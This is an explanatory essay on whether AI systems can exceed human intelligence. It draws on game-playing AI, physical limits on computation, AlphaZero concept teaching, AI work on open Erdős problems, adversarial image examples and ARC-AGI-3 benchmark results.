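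Wechsler's ratios are good evidence about bodies and about simple tasks with natural units, such as how high someone can jump. Stephenson noticed that the ratios increase with the complexity of the ability, so they might be even larger for something as complicated as physics.

### Small advantages and large results

People's achievements seem to vary much more than what Wechsler measured, even among people already good enough to enter their field. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, who found that the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. Programmers may differ by a similar factor, though researchers dispute this. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100.

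Wechsler thought geniuses were only slightly more capable than other superior people, but that this slight advantage led to vastly different results. This could happen if advantages at successive steps multiply. Suppose a scientist has to find a good problem, solve it, check the solution, write it up and persuade a journal to publish it. If one scientist succeeds twice as often as another at each of these five steps, the first publishes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 times as many papers. A narrow range of individual abilities is therefore consistent with a very wide range of results. People usually mean the abilities when they emphasise the narrow range and the results when they emphasise the wide one.

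AI Impacts adds that at most tasks, some people perform as badly as possible. A person in a coma fails at everything, and there seem to be people at every level between that and the world champion. It concludes that the human range is large compared with the range below it. It doesn't address how far intelligence could extend above the human range, where most of Yudkowsky's line lies. Even if Einstein were further from the village idiot than the village idiot is from a mouse, all three could be close together compared with their distance from the most capable minds possible.

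Alexander considers whether humans might be so far beyond other animals that even a small fraction of human ability would span a wide range. He imagines a "zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is far smarter than a chimpanzee on this scale, but the human range still covers most of it. If AI took five years to reach chimpanzee level and kept improving at the same 4 points a year, it would take another 45 years to reach Einstein's level, including about 37 between the village idiot and Einstein.

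Alexander made these scores up, so he tries a real measurement, the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size.

| Step | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse (0.5) to chimpanzee (2.5) | 2 | 5 |
| Chimpanzee (2.5) to human (7.5) | 5 | 3 |

The step from chimpanzee to human is the larger one if you subtract and the smaller one if you divide, and Alexander says he doesn't know which to use. His comparison with whales has the same problem. He says that two kinds of blue whale differ more in size than a bacterium and an elephant do, and suggests that humans may be to intelligence what whales are to size. The claim about size is true if you subtract the animals' weights but false if you divide them, because an elephant weighs more than a billion billion times as much as a bacterium, while the two kinds of whale are fairly close in weight.

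### How long AI took to cross the human range

AI Impacts also examined how long AI took to improve from weak human play to champion level in several games.

| Game | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | rating of about 1300 | rating of about 2800, world champion | about 40 years |
| Go | near beginner level | most of the way to the top professionals | about 25 years |
| Draughts | respectable amateur, 1952 | beat the second-highest-rated player ever, 1994 | about 40 years |
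| Jeopardy! | weaker champions | above the world champion, 2011 | 2 or 3 years |

The starting points are not quite comparable. A beginner at chess has a rating of about 800, so the chess programs started well above the bottom of the human range. For the quiz show Jeopardy!, AI Impacts has figures for only the top of the range and guesses that AI would have taken at least a decade to cross all of it. Grace says that backgammon took about two decades, but that AI passed people at some especially easy or narrow tasks, such as arithmetic, in years rather than decades.

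Human performance in chess also varies widely. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. A world champion is rated about 2,000 points above a beginner, so the ratio is 100,000 to 1.

These times are the most direct evidence of how much effort it takes to cross the human range, and they count against the idea that AI will cross it in a day. But they measure how long it took people to improve both computers and programs. Grace says that each doubling of computing power added 30 to 60 points to a chess program's rating. If computing power doubled every two years, it would double 20 times in 40 years. That would account for 600 to 1,200 of the 1,500 points, and better programs would account for the rest.

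An AI that gained more from each doubling of hardware could cross the range faster. Grace makes a very rough estimate that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 points to a person's chess rating. A doubling is about seven standard deviations of brain size, which would add roughly two standard deviations of intelligence if the correlation between them is a third. If half of that carries over to chess, the gain is one standard deviation of chess skill, or about 300 points. At that rate, 1,500 points would take five doublings, or ten years at one every two years. The estimate's weak point is that it extrapolates far beyond the data, since nobody has a brain twice the normal size. Grace leaves open whether human-like intelligence improves faster with hardware than chess programs do.

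Progress can also speed up partway, as it did in Go. Alexander notes that in 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it a large head start. As of September 2015, no program had ever beaten a professional in a fair game. Six months later, one beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. Researchers took decades to find the right method, but programs then covered the last part of the human range quickly.

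### Whether games exaggerate the human range

Chess and go may make people's abilities look further apart than they are, because human brains did not evolve to play them. Alexander imagines a girl with an extremely powerful gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one from blocks inside the game, but it can do only a couple of operations per second. Perhaps weak chess players similarly have powerful brains but can apply only a little of that power to chess, while masters have learned to apply much more. Masters do sometimes say that they simply see patterns on the board.

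If this is right, beginners play chess almost as badly as possible, and the gap between beginners and champions mostly reflects how much of the brain's power each person can use for the game. Alexander doubts that this can be the whole explanation. Driving depends on seeing objects and coordinating movements, which brains evolved to do, yet his impression in 2017 was that self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst and best human drivers.

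Alexander also considers whether AI spends so long in the human range because its abilities are uneven. A self-driving car might have much faster reflexes than any person but cope badly with ice or animals on the road, and so be about average overall. He still finds it surprising that such strengths and weaknesses so often average out within the human range. A reader replied that people only compare humans with computers on tasks where both have a chance, which excludes filling in spreadsheets and charming voters. This would make the time AI takes to cross the human range look long, because tasks on which AI passed humans quickly would seldom be included.

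### What language models add

Language models can attempt far more tasks than a chess program, so they are a better test of how long AI takes to cross the human range. By 2025, several critics thought language models had refuted Yudkowsky's diagram, because the models could already hold a conversation and pass exams, yet years had gone by without one that matched Einstein.

Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. But he had not changed his mind about how much room there is above Einstein, which some of his defenders considered the point of the diagram. He also noted that the time taken was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. That is short compared with the four decades that chess took, but far longer than the days or weeks some readers thought he meant.

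People disagree even about when AI reached the bottom of the human range. Yudkowsky said that models arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. But an editor's note in the *Superintelligence FAQ* says that GPT-4, released the year before, did better than 89% of people on the SAT, the LSAT and the bar exam. Both can be right if exam scores greatly overstate how capable a model is at everything else. Counting from the exam results makes AI's crossing of the human range look slower than counting from a general impression of its ability, because the count starts earlier.

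Progress in particular subjects has been faster. Two AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, 14 months after GPT-4o came out. But most adults would score zero on an olympiad paper, so a model that solves a single problem outscores the average person. Most people also can't program, and GPT-4 could already write working programs in 2023. In both subjects, the time AI takes to go from average to expert depends mainly on whether "average" means the average person or the average trained person.

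One explanation for the slow overall crossing is that the models gained knowledge faster than the ability to learn. Someone with an ordinary memory for facts who is good at solving new problems might get the same exam score as someone who has read a thousand textbooks but is slow to learn anything new. If language models are more like the second person, their climb through human exam scores reflects how quickly they accumulated knowledge, and is weak evidence of the distance between an ordinary mind and Einstein's.

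Supporters of this explanation point out that a person improves much more from 1,000 games of chess or go than a program does. But programs can easily play millions of games against themselves, so researchers have had little reason to make them learn from fewer games. The networks that play these games are also far smaller than human brains, and larger networks generally learn more from the same amount of data.

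Another explanation is that the models learned by imitation. The internet contains a huge amount of ordinary writing and very little by people like Einstein, so a model could reach an ordinary level quickly and then slow down for lack of better examples. The slowdown would then be due to the training data rather than to the gap in ability between people. Critics reply that, on the measures they trust, performance has kept rising steadily as developers use more computing power, with no clear slowdown near the human level.

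A better test would give people and models the same unfamiliar task and count how many examples each needed to learn it. If the slowest person needed 200 examples, the fastest 20 and the best model 5,000, the model would be outside the human range in learning, whatever it scored on exams. Repeating the test with each new model would show how long AI takes to go from matching the slowest person to matching the fastest.

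## Artificial systems that outperform the best humans

AI has passed the top of the human range at some tasks. Programs have beaten world champions at chess since 1997 and at go since 2016, and in 2026 language models began solving mathematical problems that no person had solved. Whether these results support the claim that intelligence can exceed the human level depends partly on why the machines do better. A faster processor, a longer search or more practice could each explain their success, and people disagree about whether any of these is intelligence.

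### What physics allows

Carlsmith's argument that intelligence could exceed the human level began with the brain's limited size, its 20 watts of power and its slow neurons. Comparing these limits with what physics allows gives a rough idea of how much higher intelligence could go.

The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres per second, so a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to travel the length of a brain, roughly 15 centimetres. In that time, light in an optical fibre travels about 300 kilometres. A computer could fill several buildings and still pass information from end to end faster than a brain does.

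Erasing a bit of information also takes a minimum amount of energy, which *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) puts at about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. With 20 watts, a system working at this minimum could rewrite 6.7 × 10²¹ bits per second, or 78 billion for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons. A typical neuron in the cortex sends about 10 bits per second. This comparison understates what the brain does, because a neuron does a lot of internal work that never appears in its output, and nobody knows how to build a useful computer that runs close to the minimum. But the gap is a factor of almost eight billion, so it would still be large even after a large correction.

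Machines can exceed the brain's energy limit without being efficient, because engineers can supply more electricity. Large AI systems already use far more power than a brain does.

These figures measure how many operations a system can perform, not how well it thinks. On problems such as searching for proofs, extra speed helps much less than a better method. Physics therefore rules out one objection to the claim about level, that brains are already as good as matter can be, but it doesn't establish how much better a larger or faster system would be at solving problems.

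### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In Twenty Questions, a good guesser can identify one of about a million (2²⁰) things, because each answer can halve the possibilities. If the other player takes a few seconds to think of something, they have chosen those 20 bits at 10 bits per second or less.

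A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each new character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist's output is about 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

Competitions supply other examples:

| Task | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
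| Memorising random 0s and 1s | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |

Zheng and Meister list higher rates for other activities, including 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. They give 39 for speaking but only 13 for listening to speech, although a listener who follows every word receives the same words the speaker produces. Much of that difference must come from how researchers measured the speed and predictability of speech, so 10 bits per second is a round number for estimates that span a factor of ten.

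Even 50 bits per second is tiny compared with what the senses take in. One cone in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in an eye can transmit about 1.6 billion.

Many people object that they see a whole scene in rich detail at a glance, which Zheng and Meister call an illusion. People see sharply only near the point they are looking at, and assume the rest is sharp because it becomes sharp whenever they look there. Another objection is that the brain might absorb a lot of information unconsciously. Zheng and Meister answer with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens saw line orientations within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and learning this takes only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. This is a good reply about the overall statistics of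 a scene, but it doesn't cover everything a brain might learn unconsciously, such as how to balance on ice.

The estimate also leaves out much of what a body does. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate includes only differences that affect the outcome of the task. It therefore includes which key a person presses, but not how hard they press it.

The biggest problem for the claim about level is that the estimate includes only results and leaves out the work behind them. A chess player who thinks for five minutes and picks one of 30 legal moves has produced about 4.9 bits, or 0.016 bits per second. A beginner who moves after five seconds has a rate 60 times higher and will probably lose. A computer that chose at random among a thousand options a thousand times a second would reach about 10,000 bits per second without any intelligence.

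The estimate does show that people take in and act on information slowly. At 10 bits per second, a person would need more than three years without sleep to absorb a billion bits, which a computer can copy in seconds. A machine without this limit could use far more evidence in each decision, even if it reasoned no better than a person.

### Games with and without a ceiling

In one game, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The first player can always win by taking one counter and then leaving a multiple of four after each turn. A child who knows this and goes first plays as well as any possible mind could.

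Draughts has a ceiling too, although it is much harder to reach. In 2007, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues announced a proof that neither side can force a win. Their program Chinook can use the proof to avoid losing, so even a far more capable opponent could only draw with it. The best human players were already near this ceiling, since most of their games against Chinook had ended in draws. Perfect players can still differ in how often they beat people who make mistakes, because some drawn positions contain more traps than others.

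The best human chess players turned out to be well below what is possible, even though nobody has solved the game. The strongest chess programs are rated more than 600 points above the highest rating any person has reached. A 600-point lead means an expected score about 32 times the opponent's. The comparison is rough because the programs' ratings come from games against one another, and top programs seldom play people. The strongest programs draw most of their games against one another unless organisers start them from lopsided positions, which suggests that they may be approaching the limit of possible play.

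The most famous example of a machine finding something that people had missed comes from Go. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo surprised Lee and the commentators with move 37, which turned out to be exceptionally strong. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games, but DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone.

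AlphaZero uses a neural network to estimate which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. A search procedure uses those estimates to explore possible continuations and choose a move. The program played against itself, and after each batch of games the training procedure adjusted the network to predict the results better and to favour the moves the search had ranked highest. The better network improved the search, which produced better games to learn from. AlphaZero became stronger than any human player without training on human games.

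### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A chess program could beat every human simply by calculating further ahead. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) examines whether AlphaZero also had ideas that human players lacked, and whether they could learn them.

One of the later layers in AlphaZero's network produces 16,384 numbers for each position. The researchers represented a concept as a set of weights for adding up these numbers. To find the concept behind a plan, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with worse ones it had considered. They looked for weights that gave the chosen continuation a higher total at every step, and preferred weights that were mostly zero to keep each concept as simple as possible.

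For example, suppose a network has only three numbers, which are (5, 2, 1) for a position in the chosen continuation and (3, 2, 4) for the corresponding position in a rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) produce totals of 5 and 3, so they pick out something that the chosen continuation has more of. The researchers also allowed for plans that worked by avoiding something, where the chosen continuation had to have the lower total.

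To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. For each candidate concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right moves in positions using the concept and trained it on examples. They kept the concept only if the earlier version then did better on examples it hadn't seen, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. Next, they kept only the concepts they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from games between human grandmasters. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts and left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

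One surviving concept involved an early bishop move that provokes the opponent into pushing a pawn in front of their king. The bishop then retreats, apparently wasting time, to the square where a grandmaster would have put it directly. The pawn's advance weakens the king enough for AlphaZero to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. Players usually value a queen at nine points and a knight and bishop at six together. In return, AlphaZero gets a better position for the rest of the game rather than an immediate attack.

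Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new ones based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or explained the concepts, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

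| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the lessons and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. Scores improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, so the standard error across concepts must be about 0.3 or more. The average gain is still more than twice that, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the evidence is weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

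The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary puzzles. The players may have learned only that the answers would be strange and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility, but they think players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway. They present the study as a proof of concept, and a sample of four players can't support much more than that.

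If the result holds up, AlphaZero had useful ideas that the best players in the world had missed, and those players could learn some of them from a few examples. This supports the claim about level for chess. It gives little support to the claim about reach, because an idea that a person can learn is not beyond human thought. Human players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but had not combined them in this way. Researchers could also recover many familiar human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, according to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*.

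The study can't show that humans can learn everything AlphaZero knows, though. The researchers discarded any concept that they could not teach to an earlier version of the program, and they looked only for concepts that simple weighted totals could represent. Either step might have excluded an idea that no human could learn. Grandmasters did not improve on some concepts, but that isn't good evidence of such ideas, because four new puzzles are too few to distinguish a concept that people can't learn from one they needed longer to study.

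Go provides evidence from a much larger group of players. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. The players made significantly better decisions after go programs surpassed humans. They also tried new moves more often, and those moves tended to be better than earlier new moves. Some of this improvement could come from memorising openings that programs often play, but people had studied go for centuries and still improved soon after they had a stronger player to learn from.

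### Open problems in mathematics

Winning at a game shows only that a machine is better than its opponents at that game. Mathematics covers a much wider range of problems, and solving one that has been open for decades means doing something nobody has done before.

Early claims about AI and open problems were unreliable. In October 2025, a manager at OpenAI announced that the company's model GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had actually found solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, had marked the ten as open because he didn't know of any solutions.

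Mathematicians now often ask for proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so they don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. As SiliconANGLE (2026) notes, a mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean version states the original problem correctly and judge whether the answer matters.

The research organisation Epoch AI used Lean to build a test with fixed rules. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open on his website in August 2026, aiming for the most difficult and interesting. Each AI model got one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours to work. It had an offline library of mathematics papers but no internet access, and had to produce a complete proof or disproof in Lean.

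Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports first results in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none. Astra solved three more when Epoch ran it again with larger budgets and different set-ups.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
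| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved two of these problems every time and three only sometimes. It made 172 attempts at other problems on the list and solved none.

The score may understate how much mathematics Astra can do, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. When another OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's conjectures about distances between points, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a full proof of an earlier theorem that the paper could cite.

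By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results in most areas of mathematics.

Some of these results are much better supported than others. By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). People have to check the rest by reading the arguments. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after publication because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of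 the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

The most striking claims, which call for the most caution, include proofs of a weak version of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to some problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* noted at the time of the release that mathematicians had not confirmed these claims. Confirming results this important can take months or years.

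Checking is slower when the papers are hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up a paper on one of his favourite problems, found it unintelligible, and said he would have rejected it immediately as a journal editor. Bad writing is a simpler explanation for this than the claim about reach, and Infobae quotes another mathematician who thought some of the papers resembled AI-generated rubbish. The claim would have better support if experts still could not follow a Lean-checked proof after someone had spent years trying to explain it well.

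The number of failures matters too. OpenAI said that each of the ten results it published in August had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many problems it had tried without success. For the October release, the company disclosed that it had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 groups answered one problem, the model produced a publishable result about 9% of the time. OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by its ChatGPT Pro service. Such per-result figures may mislead, since no single solution cost Epoch more than $1,384, but all its attempts together cost over $220,000.

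Even the Lean-checked results are hard to compare with human ability, because a problem can stay open either because it is very difficult or because few people have tried it. Bloom's list reduces that doubt, since he chose problems whose solutions would deserve a paper in a leading journal. Within about two months, a quarter had been solved. Individual mathematicians have made deeper discoveries than most of these, but none is likely to settle hundreds of open questions across most areas of mathematics in a career. AI has probably passed the best individual mathematicians in breadth and speed. Whether it has also passed them in depth depends largely on claims that nobody has finished checking.

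### Speed, search and practice

A sceptic might accept all these results and say that the machines are only faster, try more possibilities or have practised more.

Giving people more time can test whether speed explains an AI system's advantage. Grandmasters in the AlphaZero study could analyse each puzzle at length, but they found only a quarter of AlphaZero's moves. After seeing the examples, they found almost half, although they were thinking no faster than before. So on at least some puzzles, they had probably lacked an idea that longer analysis did not give them.

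A machine's advantage still counts towards a higher level when it comes from speed, as it did for the sped-up copy of a human brain. Speed is less impressive when there is no deadline, because a patient person could eventually reach the same answer.

Search is harder to separate from intelligence. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million chess positions per second and judged them by rules that people had largely written. Even at that speed, trying everything soon becomes impossible. With 30 moves available at each turn, looking ten turns ahead means considering about 600 trillion sequences. Anything that searches such a large space successfully must be good at choosing which possibilities to ignore.

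The same is true in mathematics, where the number of possible proofs grows faster than a budget can. Epoch spent about 11 times as much on its full set of attempts as on the original test, and the number of problems solved rose from two to five. The extra attempts weren't a controlled experiment, but they suggest that more searching helps Astra but isn't enough to solve most of the problems. A model that merely tried strings of symbols would have solved none. If people judge a mathematician's insight partly by how quickly she sees which approaches are hopeless, they have no good reason to treat the same ability in a machine as mere search.

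The strongest of the three objections is that these programs get far more practice than any person could. Someone who played ten games of chess a day for 60 years would play about 219,000, while programs like AlphaZero play millions against themselves. With equal practice, a talented person might well be the better player. But people don't usually think less of a champion's ability because she practised more than her rivals. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, it shouldn't matter how a system acquired that ability, but if it is the ability to learn quickly, AlphaZero's results are not evidence that it exceeds the human level.

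Changing the rules would help to distinguish these. Suppose pawns could also move backwards, and a grandmaster and a program each played 100 practice games under the new rule. If the grandmaster then won, the program's earlier superiority would have depended on experience that did not transfer well. Open mathematical problems are a natural test of this kind. Nobody knew a solution to any of Bloom's 68 problems when Epoch chose them, so Astra could not have memorised one, although it had learned from many proofs of other theorems.

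Mathematics is nevertheless unusually easy to practise. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praised Astra's results but cautioned that mathematics has clearly right or wrong answers and an endless supply of artificial exercises. Cancer research and military strategy have neither. A model can test a million attempted proofs overnight, but researchers have to follow patients for five years to learn whether a drug prevents cancer from returning in that time.

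## Whether artificial systems think in unfamiliar ways

Superhuman results in games and mathematics are weak evidence that AI systems have a different kind of thinking from people's. Better evidence comes from what these systems detect, what they get wrong, and how they represent things that people also know about.

### Signals in images that people miss

Eye doctors can't normally tell from a photograph of a retina whether it belongs to a man or a woman. Poplin and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning*, trained a neural network to do this using photographs from 284,335 patients. On patients it had not seen, the network scored an AUC of 0.97, which means that, given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, it rates the man's as more likely to be male about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

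In *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks that identified patients' self-reported race from X-rays with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99, although radiologists know of no way to do this. The researchers checked whether obvious differences between the groups could explain the result, but predictions from body-mass index alone scored only 0.55, and predictions from the patients' diseases scored 0.61. The networks could still identify race after the researchers filtered out so much detail that the images no longer looked like X-rays.

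Some of the signal may come from the X-ray equipment rather than from patients' bodies, though it would still be a real signal. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition Parameters Influence AI Recognition of Race in Chest X-rays*, found that how hospitals take and process the images affects the networks' predictions.

These networks separate images that look alike to experts, much as an extra type of cone separates some metamers. But they were also trained on far more examples with known answers than any doctor has been. A doctor who looked at one photograph from each of Poplin's patients for five seconds, and was told the answer each time, would need about 50 eight-hour days. Until people have tried similar training, nobody can tell whether they miss the signal because of how they see or because they have never had a reason to learn it.

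Image classifiers also respond to signals that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe pictures that classifiers consistently mislabel after researchers alter them too slightly for people to notice. Critics took this as proof that the programs had never learned what the objects were. One group, led by Ian Goodfellow, compared the programs to a Potemkin village, which looks convincing only from the front.

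An invisible change can have such a large effect because a program can add up tiny differences across many pixels. Suppose 10,000 pixels in a photograph each vary independently by about 1 unit of brightness from picture to picture, and are on average 0.05 units brighter in pictures of cats than in pictures of dogs. Nobody could see that difference in any one pixel. But the sum of all 10,000 is 500 units higher for cats, while chance moves it by only about 100, so a program that uses the sum will be right more than 99% of the time. Brightening those pixels by 0.05 units in a picture of a dog will almost always make the program call it a cat.

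Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether image classifiers use patterns that people cannot see. They made invisible changes to pictures so that a network put them in the wrong category, then labelled each picture with that category. To a person, the results looked like dogs labelled "cat", ships labelled "frog" and so on. The researchers then trained a new network only on these pictures. In one version of the experiment, it classified 63% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten categories. It could only have learned this from the invisible changes, so those changes must have contained patterns that help to identify real cats and frogs.

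This is good evidence that a machine can reach familiar answers in an unfamiliar way, though its vision is not completely different from ours. In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of altered pictures and asked questions such as which looked more like a cat. People chose the picture altered towards "cat" more often than chance would predict, even when neither picture looked like a cat. Human vision seems to respond weakly to some of the patterns that classifiers rely on.

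### A model that proves theorems and fails at puzzle games

Language models fail at some things that people find easy. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. The same model had scored 7.8% on a set of two-dimensional puzzle games.

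François Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation designed those games to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player can press a few keys or click on a square, and nobody explains the rules or the aim. A player might have to discover that one shape moves when they press a key, that another blocks it, and that reaching a third ends the level. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols, only basic ideas such as that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals.

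The score rewards learning in few moves. If the human baseline for a level is 10 moves and a system takes 20, the system scores (10/20)² = 25% for that level. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so a player who matches the baseline on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40% for the game.

ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept it if at least two of them finished every level, so its claim that humans can solve all the games does not mean that every human can. Many games had six or more finishers. OpenAI estimates from the published records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

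AI scores rose quickly in 2026, but they also depended on the harness, the software that passes each frame to the model and determines how much of the model's earlier work remains available to it.

| Month | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | official | private | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | official | private | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | official | private | 30.2% |
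| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | official | public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's | public | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | private | 99.9% |

The public games are easier, so scores from different sets of games can't be compared. But GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores on the public games can be, because they come from the same model. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, the score nearly tripled and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

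OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but Chollet largely accepted the point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for both kinds of memory. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning.

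Some of what looked like a strange inability in early 2026 was a memory problem that the testers had created. A person who forgot their plan after every move would also play badly, and we wouldn't take that as a sign of an alien mind. The memory problem doesn't explain all of the inability, since Astra scored far higher than earlier models when it had only its own notes.

Astra, using the Provider Adapter, took fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Models tended either to miss how a game worked or to grasp it and then play about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even on games it could solve.

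Astra's notes give some idea of how it played. It invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Most people would probably remember a picture of the board instead, but people do something similar when they write out a knitting pattern or a chess game, and a model that receives the board as text has good reason to plan in text. We also can't tell from the notes how the model arrived at them.

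### Missing training or a different kind of mind

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to keep combining superhuman abilities with odd failures for as long as its architecture differs from ours. They point out that people have blind spots too. Optical illusions fool almost everybody, and a creature immune to them might find our mistakes ridiculous.

ARC Prize offers a simpler explanation for uneven profiles. It argues that current models reason well in subjects, such as mathematics and programming, that their training covered and in which a computer could check their answers during training. On this view, a model's strengths and weaknesses show where its developers have spent money on training, and the term "jagged intelligence" is imprecise.

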